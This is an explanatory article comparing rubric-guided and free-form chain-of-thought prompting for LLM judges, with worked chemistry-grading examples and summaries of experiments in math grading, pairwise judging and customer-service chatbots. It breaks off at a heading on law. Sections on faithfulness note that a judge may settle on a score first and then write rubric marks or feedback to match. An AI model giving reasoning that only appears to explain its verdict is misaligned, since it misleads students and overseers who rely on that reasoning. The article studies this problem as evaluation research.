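# Rubric-guided and free-form chain-of-thought prompting for structured decisions by language models

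## Two ways to ask a model for a reasoned decision

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use these models to grade exam answers, check factual claims and apply written policies. Many of these jobs are *structured decisions*: the outcome must come from a fixed set (a grade, eligible or not eligible, allowed or forbidden) and should follow from criteria stated in advance. A model that grades or compares texts is called an *LLM judge*. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines judging as ordinary text generation. The model receives the case and a prompt, the instructions that accompany it, and whatever the model writes next counts as the evaluation.

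The criteria usually come as a *rubric*, a written list that often includes weights or a description of each score level. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for this kind of grading, distinguishes holistic rubrics, where the judge gives one overall score with all the criteria in mind, from analytic rubrics, where it judges each criterion separately. An analytic rubric also needs an *aggregation rule* to combine the separate judgements into one decision.

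People who prompt a model to reason before it decides can either leave the steps open or require it to work through a rubric. They use a rubric in the hope that the decision will depend on the intended criteria and little else.

### One chemistry answer, three prompts

Sonkar, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Long Answer Grading with RiceChem Dataset*, published 1,264 long answers from a college chemistry course, which teaching assistants had marked true or false against rubric items. One question gives the energies needed to remove the third, fourth and fifth electrons from a silicon atom: 3,231, 4,356 and 16,091 kilojoules per mole. Students must explain why each electron takes more energy than the last, and why the fifth takes so much more. The real rubric has eight items. Here is a shortened version with four, and with point values chosen for illustration:

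- A (3 points): the fifth electron comes from an inner shell, closer to the nucleus.
- B (2 points): each removal leaves less repulsion among the remaining electrons.
- C (2 points): the third and fourth electrons come from the same shell and feel the same core charge, which is the pull of the nucleus left over after the inner electrons screen part of it.
- D (1 point): the answer connects an electron's potential energy to the energy needed to remove it.

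Suppose a student writes: "When an electron leaves, the others repel each other less, so the next one is held more tightly. The fifth is by far the hardest because it comes from the second shell instead of the third, much nearer the nucleus." This answer meets A and B. The student doesn't mention core charge or potential energy, so the answer fails C and D and scores 3 + 2 = 5 out of 8.

There are three ways to ask a model for that score. The outputs in the table are fictional.

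| Way of asking | Instruction after the question, the rubric and the student's answer | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Give a score from 0 to 8. Write only the number. | 5 |
| Free-form chain-of-thought | Think step by step, then give a score from 0 to 8. | The student sees that repulsion falls and explains the jump at the fifth electron. The answer is clear and well organised, if a little short. Score: 6 |
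| Rubric-guided chain-of-thought | For each of A to D, write true or false with a reason. Then add up the points for the true ones. | A: true, names the second shell. B: true, says repulsion falls. C: false, no core charge. D: false, no potential energy. 3 + 2 = 5 |

In *direct answering*, the model decides without writing any reasoning first. In *free-form chain-of-thought*, the model reasons in writing before deciding, but the prompt does not prescribe the steps. In *rubric-guided chain-of-thought*, the prompt requires the reasoning to go through the rubric's criteria. All three prompts can include the rubric, as they do here. If only the third includes it, any improvement may come from knowing the criteria or from writing about them, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

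Teachers do write rubrics this short. *SteLLA* (2025), a system for grading short college answers, uses a question about whether molecules mix with water. The instructor supplied four criteria worth one point each and a *reference answer*, a correct solution for the grader to compare with the student's. In the reference answer, the first molecule is non-polar because it consists only of carbon and hydrogen. One student wrote instead that the molecule has no lone pairs and no special hydrogens. A human or machine grader still has to decide whether the two explanations are equivalent.

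The aggregation rule in the silicon example is a weighted sum, 3A + 2B + 2C + D, with each letter 1 if true and 0 if false. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) instead graded the original eight-item version by giving one point for each true item. Two of those items exclude each other (the student "correctly" or "partially" explains a relationship), so a perfect answer gets 7 out of 8. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points to a more general limit, which is that a weighted sum treats every criterion as independent of the others. An examiner who would give the point for D only to students who also got B needs a different rule.

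### Where the prompts came from

Free-form chain-of-thought dates from January 2022. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a handful of example questions into the prompt, each with a step-by-step solution before the answer. The baseline, direct answering, used the same kind of examples with only the answers. On GSM8K, a test of school-level math word problems, the worked examples more than doubled the accuracy of OpenAI's largest GPT model and Google's largest PaLM model. Models well below 100 billion parameters did not improve, and they wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

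Four months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The method calls the model once to produce the reasoning and again, with that reasoning pasted in after the question, to get the answer. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% on an arithmetic test called MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, but brought no gain on two tests of common sense. Grading a chemistry answer takes a little arithmetic and a lot of careful reading, so these results don't settle whether the method would help with grading.

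Rubric-based graders followed in 2023. In March, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, gave GPT-4 a definition of a criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary on a scale of 1 to 5, and a list of evaluation steps that the model had written from that definition, such as reading the article, comparing the summary with it and assigning a score. The prompt ends in a form marked "scores ONLY". By the definitions above, this is direct answering with a detailed rubric, although Liu and colleagues call the steps a chain of thought. The steps are a procedure for grading any summary, and the form leaves no room for a judgement on a particular summary before the score.

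The effect of the steps was also small. Liu and colleagues measured the Spearman *correlation* between the model's scores and human ratings, which is 1 when both put the cases in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them. Judges tend to give many cases the same score, often 3 out of 5, so the method averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. Removing this averaging had a similar effect, lowering the correlation to 0.502.

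Kim, Shin and colleagues came closer to rubric-guided reasoning in *Prometheus* (October 2023). They trained an open model of 13 billion parameters on 100,000 graded responses, which GPT-4 had written for 1,000 rubrics. The model takes as input the task, the response, a reference answer and a rubric that describes every score from 1 to 5. It writes feedback on the response before giving a score. On 45 rubrics, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with those of human graders (a measure of how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line), compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

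Rubrics were first used for grading and are now also used in training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes methods that use the weighted sum of the criterion scores as the reward a model learns to increase. If the judge drifts from its rubric during training, the harm goes beyond a few wrong grades because another model learns from the judge's errors.

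### How written reasoning can affect the verdict

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes the probabilities for each new token from all the text before it, including its own output. In direct answering, the model draws its decision y from P(y | x), the probability of each score given the case x. With written reasoning, it first draws its written judgements on the criteria, m, from P(m | x), and then draws y from P(y | x, m).

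The case x is still there in the second step. Once the model has written "C: false", it can use those words when it comes to the total, and it can also look straight back at the student's answer and score that. As a graph:

```
case ───► judgements on the criteria ───► decision
  │                                          ▲
  └──────────────────────────────────────────┘
                 direct path
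```

At one extreme, the decision depends only on the judgements. In the silicon example, the total would then always equal 3A + 2B + 2C + D, even if the model's marks were wrong. At the other extreme, P(y | x, m) equals P(y | x), and the marks have no influence on the score. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the written reasoning causes the decision. Somov and colleagues measure faithfulness with this graph.

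Wei and colleagues found some early evidence that written reasoning helps a model reach its answer, at least in math. When the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning. The same was true when it wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, so extra length alone does not explain the gain. These results are averages over many problems, but *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) examines individual GSM8K problems that the model solved correctly. It finds that the answer depended heavily on the written steps in some problems and hardly at all in others. A correct answer therefore does not show whether the model relied on its written steps. Rubrics do not guarantee that reliance either, since the models that Somov and colleagues tested often failed to follow a checklist after it was edited.

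### Why a rubric might help, and why it might not

One argument for using a rubric is that it brings the criteria closer to the decision. A policy or marking scheme can appear thousands of words before the model's verdict. When the model works through the criteria, it restates them and applies them to the case just before it decides. This explanation is plausible but needs testing.

Rubric-guided reasoning also leaves less room for considerations outside the rubric. The free-form output in the table praised the answer for being clear and well organised, which none of the four criteria mention, and its score was a point too high. Rao and Callison-Burch worry about a related problem, the halo effect, where a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on the rest. Their toolkit has the model judge each criterion in a separate call, which is a stronger safeguard than a single rubric-guided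 prompt, where the model already has its verdict on A in its context when it judges B.

Rubric-guided reasoning is also easier to check. A reviewer can compare "A: true, names the second shell" with what the student wrote in a few seconds, but "The answer is well organised" gives them very little to verify. *SoK* (2026), on grading law exams, goes further and proposes a judge that must support its marks with quotations. Ordinary code checks that the quotations are real and computes the total. If a quotation fails the check, the system logs an error and the student loses no marks.

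The most serious objection is that the model may fill in the rubric to fit a verdict it has already reached. Suppose the student's answer reads like a 7. That impression can tip the model towards marking C true, since the student did mention the third shell, and the marks then add up to 7. A reader who sees only the completed form cannot tell that the impression produced both the marks and the total. Free-form reasoning has the same weakness, but the rubric may mislead readers more, because a completed form looks like evidence that the model followed the procedure.

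Vague or overlapping criteria make this easier. *PRBench* (2025), a collection of expert rubrics for finance and law, requires that each criterion test exactly one thing, that most readers agree on whether a response meets it, and that no two criteria penalize the same mistake. Criterion C breaks the first rule because it requires both the same shell and the same core charge. The sample answer suggests one but omits the other, so a generous grader could argue for the two points.

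*PRBench* also requires the criteria to be complete as a set, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. If the student had added that the nucleus gains protons as the electrons leave, the score would still be 5, because no criterion covers that serious error. A free-form grader might well have caught it and taken off a point. That grade would be closer to a chemist's judgement but further from the stated rule, so whether it is better depends on what the examiner wants. Rubrics can include penalties with negative weights, as Rao and Callison-Burch allow, but someone has to anticipate the error.

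Finally, the model can score every criterion correctly and still get the total wrong. This should be rare with four items, but it becomes a significant source of error with twenty items, unequal weights and a few penalties. It is also the easiest source of error to remove, since a line of code can calculate the total.

### What "tied to the criteria" can mean

The phrase covers at least four properties, and a judge can have some of them without the others.

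Researchers most often measure *agreement with experts*, such as whether the judge gives a 5 where the examiner gives a 5. In the silicon example, a 5 can come from A and B, from A and C, or from B, C and D together, so a judge can match the examiner's score while getting most of the marks wrong. Comparing the marks criterion by criterion avoids this problem, but individual marks can still match by luck. The teaching assistants in the RiceChem data marked 58% of the items true, so a judge that always writes "true" agrees with them 58% of the time.

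*Kappa* corrects for that by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be, (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), so that perfect agreement scores 1 and the judge that always writes "true" scores 0. In early 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, judge the same research reports. The models gave the same verdict on 78.5% of the criteria, but chance alone would have produced agreement of about 54%, so kappa was only 0.53. Krippendorff's *alpha* makes the same kind of correction for any number of graders, and it can treat near misses on a scale as less serious than wide ones. Experts can disagree so much on this measure that they don't provide much of a standard for a judge to agree with. Liu and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.07 among people who compared summaries written by humans and by a model.

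Correlation is a less strict test because constant leniency doesn't lower it. In another of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, Gemini 3 Flash graded 100 chatbot conversations and reached a Spearman correlation of 0.810 with the reference labels, but its scores were too high by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be about 1.4 points too many on the silicon question. An error of this size matters a great deal when deciding who passes, even though it hardly affects how a class is ranked.

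*Repeatability* means that a judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same case again, even if that verdict is wrong. *RubricCraft* (2026) measures it by grading the same spreadsheet work three times and counting how often the verdict changes. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), repeated verdicts on single criteria for medical and science answers matched 94.6% to 95.2% of the time. Most of those verdicts were that the answer met the criterion, so much of this agreement would have happened by chance.

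*Causal reliance on the criteria* is faithfulness applied to a rubric. It means that when the judgements change, the decision changes as the aggregation rule requires. If someone switches B from true to false in the model's reasoning and asks the model to finish, the total should drop from 5 to 3. An *intervention* is a deliberate edit like this one, to the reasoning, the rubric or the case. A judge can pass this test and still be a bad grader if it adds up its marks correctly but the marks are wrong.

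*Stability under irrelevant changes* means that the score stays at 5 when the student's answer gets a more confident tone or a note saying that another grader gave it full marks. Such a detail is a *cue*, information that should not affect the decision. The score should also stay the same after a rewording that keeps the meaning, which is *paraphrase stability*. In a *distribution shift*, by contrast, the cases themselves differ from those used to develop the prompt or the model, as when a judge built for chemistry answers is given legal ones. The right verdicts may well differ for the new cases, so the question is whether agreement and causal reliance persist.

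A judge that gave every student a 5 would be perfectly repeatable and stable but useless. Gu and colleagues define a reliable judge by consistency, robustness and alignment with human judgement, which correspond roughly to repeatability, stability and agreement. Their definition omits causal reliance, the property that scores alone cannot establish, because a judge that takes the direct path can produce the same scores as one that follows its rubric.

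## Grading experiments that compare rubrics and reasoning directly

To separate the effect of a rubric from that of written reasoning, an experiment needs four versions of the prompt: one with both, one with only the criteria, one with only the reasoning, and one with neither. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) ran this comparison in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*.

### Criteria and reasoning, one at a time

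The judge, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, scored answers from three weaker models on BIGGEN-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that test skills such as following instructions, reasoning and using tools. Each task has handwritten criteria that state what to assess and describe an answer at each score from 1 to 5.

In the full version, GPT-4o received the criteria and a reference answer, and had to write feedback "strictly based on the score rubric" before giving a score. This is rubric-guided chain-of-thought, although the rubric is a single scale rather than a checklist. Yamauchi and colleagues removed the reasoning by ending the prompt so that the model could only continue with a number. They removed the criteria by switching to an older prompt that names general qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. They scored every answer five times and correlated the average scores with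 human scores.

| What GPT-4o had to work with | Correlation, with a reference answer | Correlation, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and written reasoning | 0.666 | 0.638 |
| Criteria alone | 0.664 | 0.641 |
| Written reasoning alone | 0.591 | 0.487 |
| Neither | 0.570 | 0.422 |

Relative to the bottom entry in the middle column, adding the criteria raises the correlation by 0.094, and adding the reasoning instead raises it by 0.021. A judge with both reached 0.666, below the 0.685 it would have reached if the two gains added up. Once the criteria were in the prompt, adding the reasoning raised the correlation by only 0.002, which is too little to mean anything.

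Reasoning helped most when the judge had neither criteria nor a reference answer, raising the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. A likely explanation is that a judge without a standard has to make one up, and writing out its reasoning helps it do so. Criteria alone still worked much better than reasoning without them, raising the same judge's correlation to 0.641.

Averaging several scores given without reasoning provides some of that benefit. When Yamauchi and colleagues used the model's single most likely output instead of an average of five, reasoning without criteria appeared to help more. The results were 0.571 with reasoning and 0.507 without it when the model had a reference answer, and 0.466 and 0.378 when it did not. With criteria and a reference answer, reasoning made no difference under either method.

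Llama-3.1-70B, a second judge, also did worse without the criteria, falling from 0.641 to 0.555, but Yamauchi and colleagues compared reasoning with direct answering only on GPT-4o. The criteria did not need to be very detailed, since describing only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five.

Repeatability, which Yamauchi and colleagues measured as Krippendorff's alpha across the five runs, followed a similar pattern. With the criteria and the reference answer, alpha was about 0.91 whether or not GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning first. Without the criteria, reasoning raised alpha from 0.818 to 0.909. Reasoning had its largest effect on EvalBiasBench, a set that includes flawed answers likely to fool a judge, where it raised alpha from 0.647 to 0.869 for a judge with the criteria but no reference answer.

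However, a high alpha shows only that a model grades consistently, and its standard may still differ from the human graders'. GPT-4o with reasoning was about as repeatable without the criteria (0.909) as with them (0.908), but its correlation with human scores was 0.075 lower without them.

The design has two weaknesses. Removing the criteria meant replacing most of the prompt, so the 0.094 includes any effect of the other wording changes. The design also has no version in which the judge has the criteria but reasons freely, as in the second row of the silicon example. Comparing against that version would show what is added by using the rubric to guide the reasoning.

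### Free and prescribed steps in mathematics

*Rethinking LLM Judges*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, comes closer to that comparison. Five models graded solutions to competition problems without written reasoning, with unconstrained reasoning and with structured reasoning. People had already graded the solutions, which came from two collections, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench.

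Unconstrained reasoning had no significant effect on agreement with the human grades, and it often made the scores less consistent. Structured reasoning restored the consistency and often agreed with the human grades better than scoring without reasoning did. The pattern was strongest for *reasoning models*, such as DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

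The drop in consistency seems to contradict Yamauchi and colleagues, who mostly found that reasoning raised repeatability or left it unchanged. The task may explain the difference. Free reasoning about a long proof can proceed in many ways, so a judge may catch a gap in the fourth line on one run and miss it on the next. Prescribed steps would direct the judge to the same parts of the proof each time.

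*U-MATH* (Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues, 2024) had already compared "think step by step" with prescribed steps on a simpler kind of mathematical grading. Its µ-MATH dataset contains 1,084 model-written solutions to university problems. A language model acting as judge sees the problem, the correct answer and a solution, and decides whether the solution is correct. One prompt described the task and asked the judge to think step by step, and the other told it which steps to follow.

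The score is macro F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for the two verdicts. Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the cases that deserve that verdict it catches. A perfect judge scores 100.

| Judge | Think step by step | Prescribed steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.8 | 81.5 | +11.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.1 | 74.8 | +6.7 |
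| GPT-4o | 74.2 | 77.4 | +3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.5 | 80.6 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68.2 | 61.0 | −7.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 83.8 | 84.3 | +0.5 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 90.2 | 90.1 | −0.1 |

Ten of the 14 ordinary models did better with the prescribed steps, by half a point to almost 12 points. The average change across all 14 was a gain of about two points, but this average poorly predicts the effect on any one model. A developer who tested only Gemini would conclude that prescribed steps are essential, even though Llama did worse with them. Llama also gave more inconclusive outputs with the steps, which Chernyshev and colleagues counted as errors, so at least part of its loss came from failing to give a verdict rather than from bad judgement.

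None of the six reasoning models' scores changed by more than 1.4 points. In *Rethinking LLM Judges*, by contrast, reasoning models gained the most from structure. But the two studies use different baselines. *Rethinking LLM Judges* measured the gain over a prompt with no written reasoning, while Chernyshev and colleagues compared two prompts that both ask for written reasoning. Checking a final answer against the correct one is also easier than grading a whole argument, which leaves less room for structure to help.

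Prescribed steps also made DeepSeek-V3's accuracy depend less on which model wrote the solution, an effect not visible in the overall scores. Judges tended to do better on solutions written by Llama than on those written by Qwen. With "think step by step", DeepSeek-V3 scored 86.2 on Llama's solutions and 76.0 on Qwen's. With prescribed steps, it scored 81.2 and 81.8, so the gap shrank from about ten points to less than one, although its overall score fell slightly. The Llama model was much smaller and probably made more obvious mistakes, which could explain the original gap without favouritism. A teacher might still reasonably prefer the more consistent accuracy that came with prescribed steps.

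Both studies test structure in a broad sense, which can mean a set order of steps with no list of what earns points. Their results support telling a judge how to proceed, at least for some models, but provide less evidence about whether that procedure should be a rubric.

### Reference solutions

The most dependable prompt in *Rethinking LLM Judges* had the model compare the student's solution with a reference solution in a single pass. It ranked among the top three for all five models and first for three of them. More elaborate methods, including G-Eval (Liu and colleagues), debates, and a procedure in which the model checks its own draft, did consistently worse.

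*Mixture of Graders*, a 2026 study on the same two collections, qualifies this advice. It tested 13 grading strategies and found that comparison with a reference was best on average, but not for every problem. The best strategy for a given problem, chosen in hindsight, differed from the best default in 76% of cases. That figure is weak evidence against a single default, because if all 13 strategies were equally good, the winner would differ from the default by chance in 12 cases out of 13, or 92%. The stronger evidence is that a small model could learn to pick a strategy from the problem and the reference solution alone. On Putnam-AXIOM-Grading, it beat the best fixed strategy for every open-weight judge and reduced squared error by up to 27.8%.

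A reference solution provides some of the same guidance as a rubric because it shows the judge what the examiner expected. Yamauchi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. For a judge that reasoned in writing, adding a reference answer raised the correlation by 0.104 without criteria but by only 0.028 with them. However, a reference solution doesn't show how many points each part is worth. It may also lead the judge to mark down a student who takes a different but valid approach, as the student in *SteLLA* did with lone pairs.

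Language models that grade proofs tend to use both rubrics and reasoning. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) describes a trial with OpenAI's o3-mini in which every prompt contained the rubric. The researchers tried adding a graded example, an instruction to explain the reasoning, or the instructor's solution, and chose the instructor's solution. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), which covers 435 model-written proofs, the best grader combined a strong reasoning model with reference solutions and marking schemes. Its scores were off by an average of 0.926 points on a scale from 0 to 7. Such results depend on a well-worded marking scheme, since small flaws in phrasing often misled the judges in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026).

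### The whole rubric at once, or one criterion at a time

The evidence is mixed on whether judging each criterion separately, as Rao and Callison-Burch do, improves the final grade.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of applying a rubric, using five models. The test material, all graded by experts, consisted of persuasive essays, two kinds of biology task and attempts to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. The simplest method, putting the whole rubric into one prompt, cut the average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline graders. Breaking the criteria into smaller ones did consistently worse than simpler methods. Going through a list of items looked useful only for small models or very long lists, and even then Dev and colleagues advise comparing it with the single prompt.

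*Beyond Gold Standards* (2025) reports the opposite for a more technical task, judging translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Judges that scored separate aspects of a translation agreed with people consistently better than judges that gave one overall score. Small models that scored the aspects separately could even beat larger ones that didn't. *RefGrader* (2025) also supports using more steps. When grading in one step, Gemini 2.5 Pro could reliably flag wrong proofs but was bad at awarding partial credit. To address this, *RefGrader* introduced a grader that first derives a rubric from reference solutions and then works through several stages.

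The results may disagree because the material being graded differs. A Lean statement's validity is fairly separate from whether it means the same as the original, and a theorem prover can settle whether it is valid. The qualities of an essay are harder to separate. An expert who gives an essay a 4 may be weighing a strong argument against weak evidence in a way that no sum of separate marks reproduces. If so, splitting the rubric will hurt grading most where the experts themselves grade holistically, even though it makes each mark easier to check.

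### Judges that reason without being asked

Many recent models reason before answering, regardless of what the prompt requests. Since these models almost never answer directly in the strict sense, the practical choices are how much they should reason and what the prompt should contain.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used small Qwen 3 models whose "thinking" can be switched on and off. The model had to pick the better of two responses to a request. It judged each pair in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first response would not improve its accuracy. With thinking off, the researchers tried adding examples, a reference answer from a stronger model, or a rubric written for the request's category. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in percent.

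| Version of the judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking, nothing added | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| No thinking, seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 |
| No thinking, reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| No thinking, rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |
| Thinking, nothing added | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

Thinking performed best in three of the four categories. On reasoning problems it added 19 points, while the rubric added barely one. It also needed fairly little computation, at 1.5 to 2.5 times that of the plain judge, whereas providing seven examples took seven to nine times as much as the plain judge.

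On safety, by contrast, rubrics helped more than thinking did, and their content may explain why. They defined a proper refusal and penalized responses that hedged, amplified harmful content, or refused harmless requests. A model can work out by thinking whether a calculation is right, but it is much less likely to work out where a particular organisation has chosen to draw the line between caution and unhelpfulness. The difference was larger for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose safety score rose from 71.6% to 84.5% with the rubric but only to 71.7% with thinking.

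The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, is an exception. Its accuracy on safety was 44.0% with the rubric and 48.1% with thinking, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Jayarao and colleagues do not report giving the thinking judge the rubric, which would be the obvious next step. Apollo Research (2026) offers a hint about the combination from a test in which every judge had a severity rubric and had to write a structured rationale. Built-in thinking helped the small judges but made little difference to the strongest ones. Writing the rationale may already have provided the benefit that thinking would otherwise provide.

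### Recent models with the answer in front of them

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One task had 600 items, each with a very hard exam question, the verified answer and a response by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge had to decide whether the response was correct. They tested each model with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 judges.

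The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, but their own verdicts determined most of the answers they were scored against. Where at least 90% of the judges agreed on an item, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth. They resolved the remaining 47 items by hand. All 60 judges were therefore right by definition on the 429 items where they were unanimous, and at least 90% of them were right by definition on another 124. The average could not have fallen below about 90%, even if every judge had been wrong on all 47 items resolved by hand.

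Accuracy hardly changed between the shortest and longest prompts, but the mix of errors did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong response. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, and it fell for nine of the ten models. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes about 21 errors on 600 items. At these rates, it would accept about 17 wrong responses and reject about 4 right ones with the shortest prompt, and accept about 11 and reject about 10 with the longest.

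The experiment doesn't show whether the written criteria made the judges stricter. The long prompt contains detailed instructions, classification principles, a step-by-step procedure and a larger set of examples, and any of these could have had that effect.

Stricter grading is also not always better. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), six recent model configurations graded seven exam questions too harshly under the baseline prompt. Telling them to be liberal with partial credit reduced the error for every model family. *Beyond Benchmarks* found model judges too generous with competition proofs, so when three of them roughly agreed, it kept the lowest score. Whether a detailed prompt corrects or overcorrects a judge depends on how harsh or generous the judge was without it.

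Lower reasoning effort had no meaningful effect on accuracy or leniency for Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges, whereas thinking gained 19 points on reasoning problems in the Qwen test. The Qwen judges had to work out which response was right, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff's were given the verified answer and only had to compare the response with it, which takes less reasoning. The low-effort setting also still involved some reasoning.

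Their other task, rating how positive or how toxic a sentence is, has no verified answer. Here the long prompt explained what points on the scale meant, much as a rubric does, and again included extra examples. It made almost no difference for sentiment, where people agree fairly well. For toxicity, where they agree less, it reduced the average deviation from human ratings from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale.

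The choice of scale could shift toxicity ratings much further, by as much as 0.93 points. The main cause was a scale from −3 to 3, on which the judges rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the models took 0 to mean "neutral" rather than the middle of the range. Longer prompts reduced the problem. This suggests that a rubric helps partly just by defining what the numbers mean.

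### Equal agreement, different reasons

The shift in leniency barely showed in the accuracy figures, and the µ-MATH results contain a starker case. With prescribed steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-Math 72B had nearly the same F1 score, 74.8 and 74.0. But Claude approved 62.5% of the correct solutions and rejected 89.5% of the wrong ones, while Qwen approved 80.9% and rejected 66.8%. A single agreement score doesn't show that a student with a correct but unusual solution would be much better off with Qwen.

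Splitting the errors by type solves that problem, but it still doesn't reveal why a judge reached a verdict. Take GPT-4o's correlations of 0.666 with written feedback and 0.664 without it. At least three explanations fit:

- The model settles on a score first and writes feedback to match, so taking the feedback away changes nothing.
- The model works out the score in its feedback when it may write, and does an equivalent evaluation internally when it may not.
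- The feedback changes many individual scores, but improves about as many as it spoils, so the correlation stays where it was.

Comparing the two sets of scores answer by answer would test the third explanation. The first two can produce identical scores and feedback, so researchers would have to alter the feedback to tell them apart. The difference matters to a student who reads the feedback to learn why an answer lost two points, because the feedback contains the reason under the second explanation but may only offer something that sounds like a reason under the first.

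## Experiments on rules in law, medicine and customer service

Rules for serving a customer or deciding a lawsuit are harder for a model to apply than criteria for grading an essay, which the model usually has in full and which all apply. Many of these rules apply only under certain conditions, some lapse once someone has acted on them, and a legal test may join its parts with "and" and "or". A model can judge each part correctly and still get the case wrong because it overlooked a rule or combined the parts incorrectly.

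### Customer service: repeating the rule before applying it

*Attentive Reasoning Queries* (Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz, 2025) tested prescribed reasoning in Parlant, an open-source framework for building customer-service chatbots. A business writes guidelines for its chatbot in the form "When X, then Y". For each reply, the model decides which guidelines are active, then which software tools to use, and then what to write.

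A chatbot can't choose the active guidelines by matching conditions alone. A pizzeria's chatbot, for example, might have two guidelines that apply when a customer is ordering a pizza: offer a two-for-one deal, and never recommend pineapple. Both have the same condition, but the chatbot should make the offer once and avoid pineapple for the whole order.

Attentive reasoning queries (ARQs) are fixed questions that the model must answer before it decides. The questions are written as field names in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that software can read, and the model fills in the answers. In one example from Karov and colleagues, a chatbot has a guideline to check the stock when a customer asks for a drink. Suppose it has already checked for cola, and the customer now asks for lemonade as well. Here is a shortened version of the form, with invented answers.

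| What the form asks for | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| The guideline's condition, repeated | A client asks for a drink |
| Whether the condition holds, and why | Yes, the customer has just asked for lemonade |
| The guideline's action, repeated | Check if the drink is in stock |
| Whether the chatbot has already done this | Yes, for the cola |
| Whether something new calls for doing it again | Yes, lemonade is a different drink |
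| How strongly the guideline applies, from 1 to 10 | 9 |

A score of 6 or more activates the guideline. Repeating the condition and the action is meant to bring the rule closer to the decision, since models tend to recall text near the end of their input better than text in the middle. Karov and colleagues did not test this explanation separately. The form has no rule for combining the answers into a score, so the model could answer every question correctly and still give a score that doesn't follow from its answers.

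The experiment compared ARQs with free-form chain-of-thought and direct answering on 87 scenarios, using two 2024 versions of GPT-4o. Each scenario ran five times. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Choosing guidelines (22 scenarios) | Full replies (65 scenarios) | All 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 70.4 | 85.3 | 81.5 |
| Free-form chain-of-thought | 80.9 | 87.8 | 86.1 |
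| ARQs | 84.2 | 92.2 | 90.2 |

ARQs scored 4.1 points higher than free-form reasoning and 8.6 points higher than direct answering. When the model only had to choose guidelines, ARQs gained 13.8 points over direct answering and free-form reasoning gained 10.4. For full replies, ARQs gained 6.9 points and free-form reasoning only 2.5. The scenarios that ARQs passed and free-form reasoning failed mostly required the model to apply a guideline a second time or to avoid offering a service the business had never mentioned. Karov and colleagues had designed the questions around known failures, so it makes sense that the gains appeared there.

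The 4.1-point advantage amounts to about three and a half scenarios out of 87, and there are other reasons to treat it with caution. All three authors work at Emcie, the company that makes Parlant, and the scenarios came from Parlant's own test suite. Karov and colleagues themselves recommend testing on conversations that weren't used to develop the ARQs. The worked examples in the ARQ prompts also showed the questions with their answers filled in, while those in the free-form prompts showed only the final response. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the examples of good reasoning, which a free-form prompt could also include.

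The effect of prescribed questions (ARQs) on output length depended on the task. For choosing guidelines, output averaged 289 tokens with ARQs and 405 with free-form reasoning. For writing messages, it averaged 596 tokens with ARQs and 330 with free-form reasoning.

### Law: one element at a time

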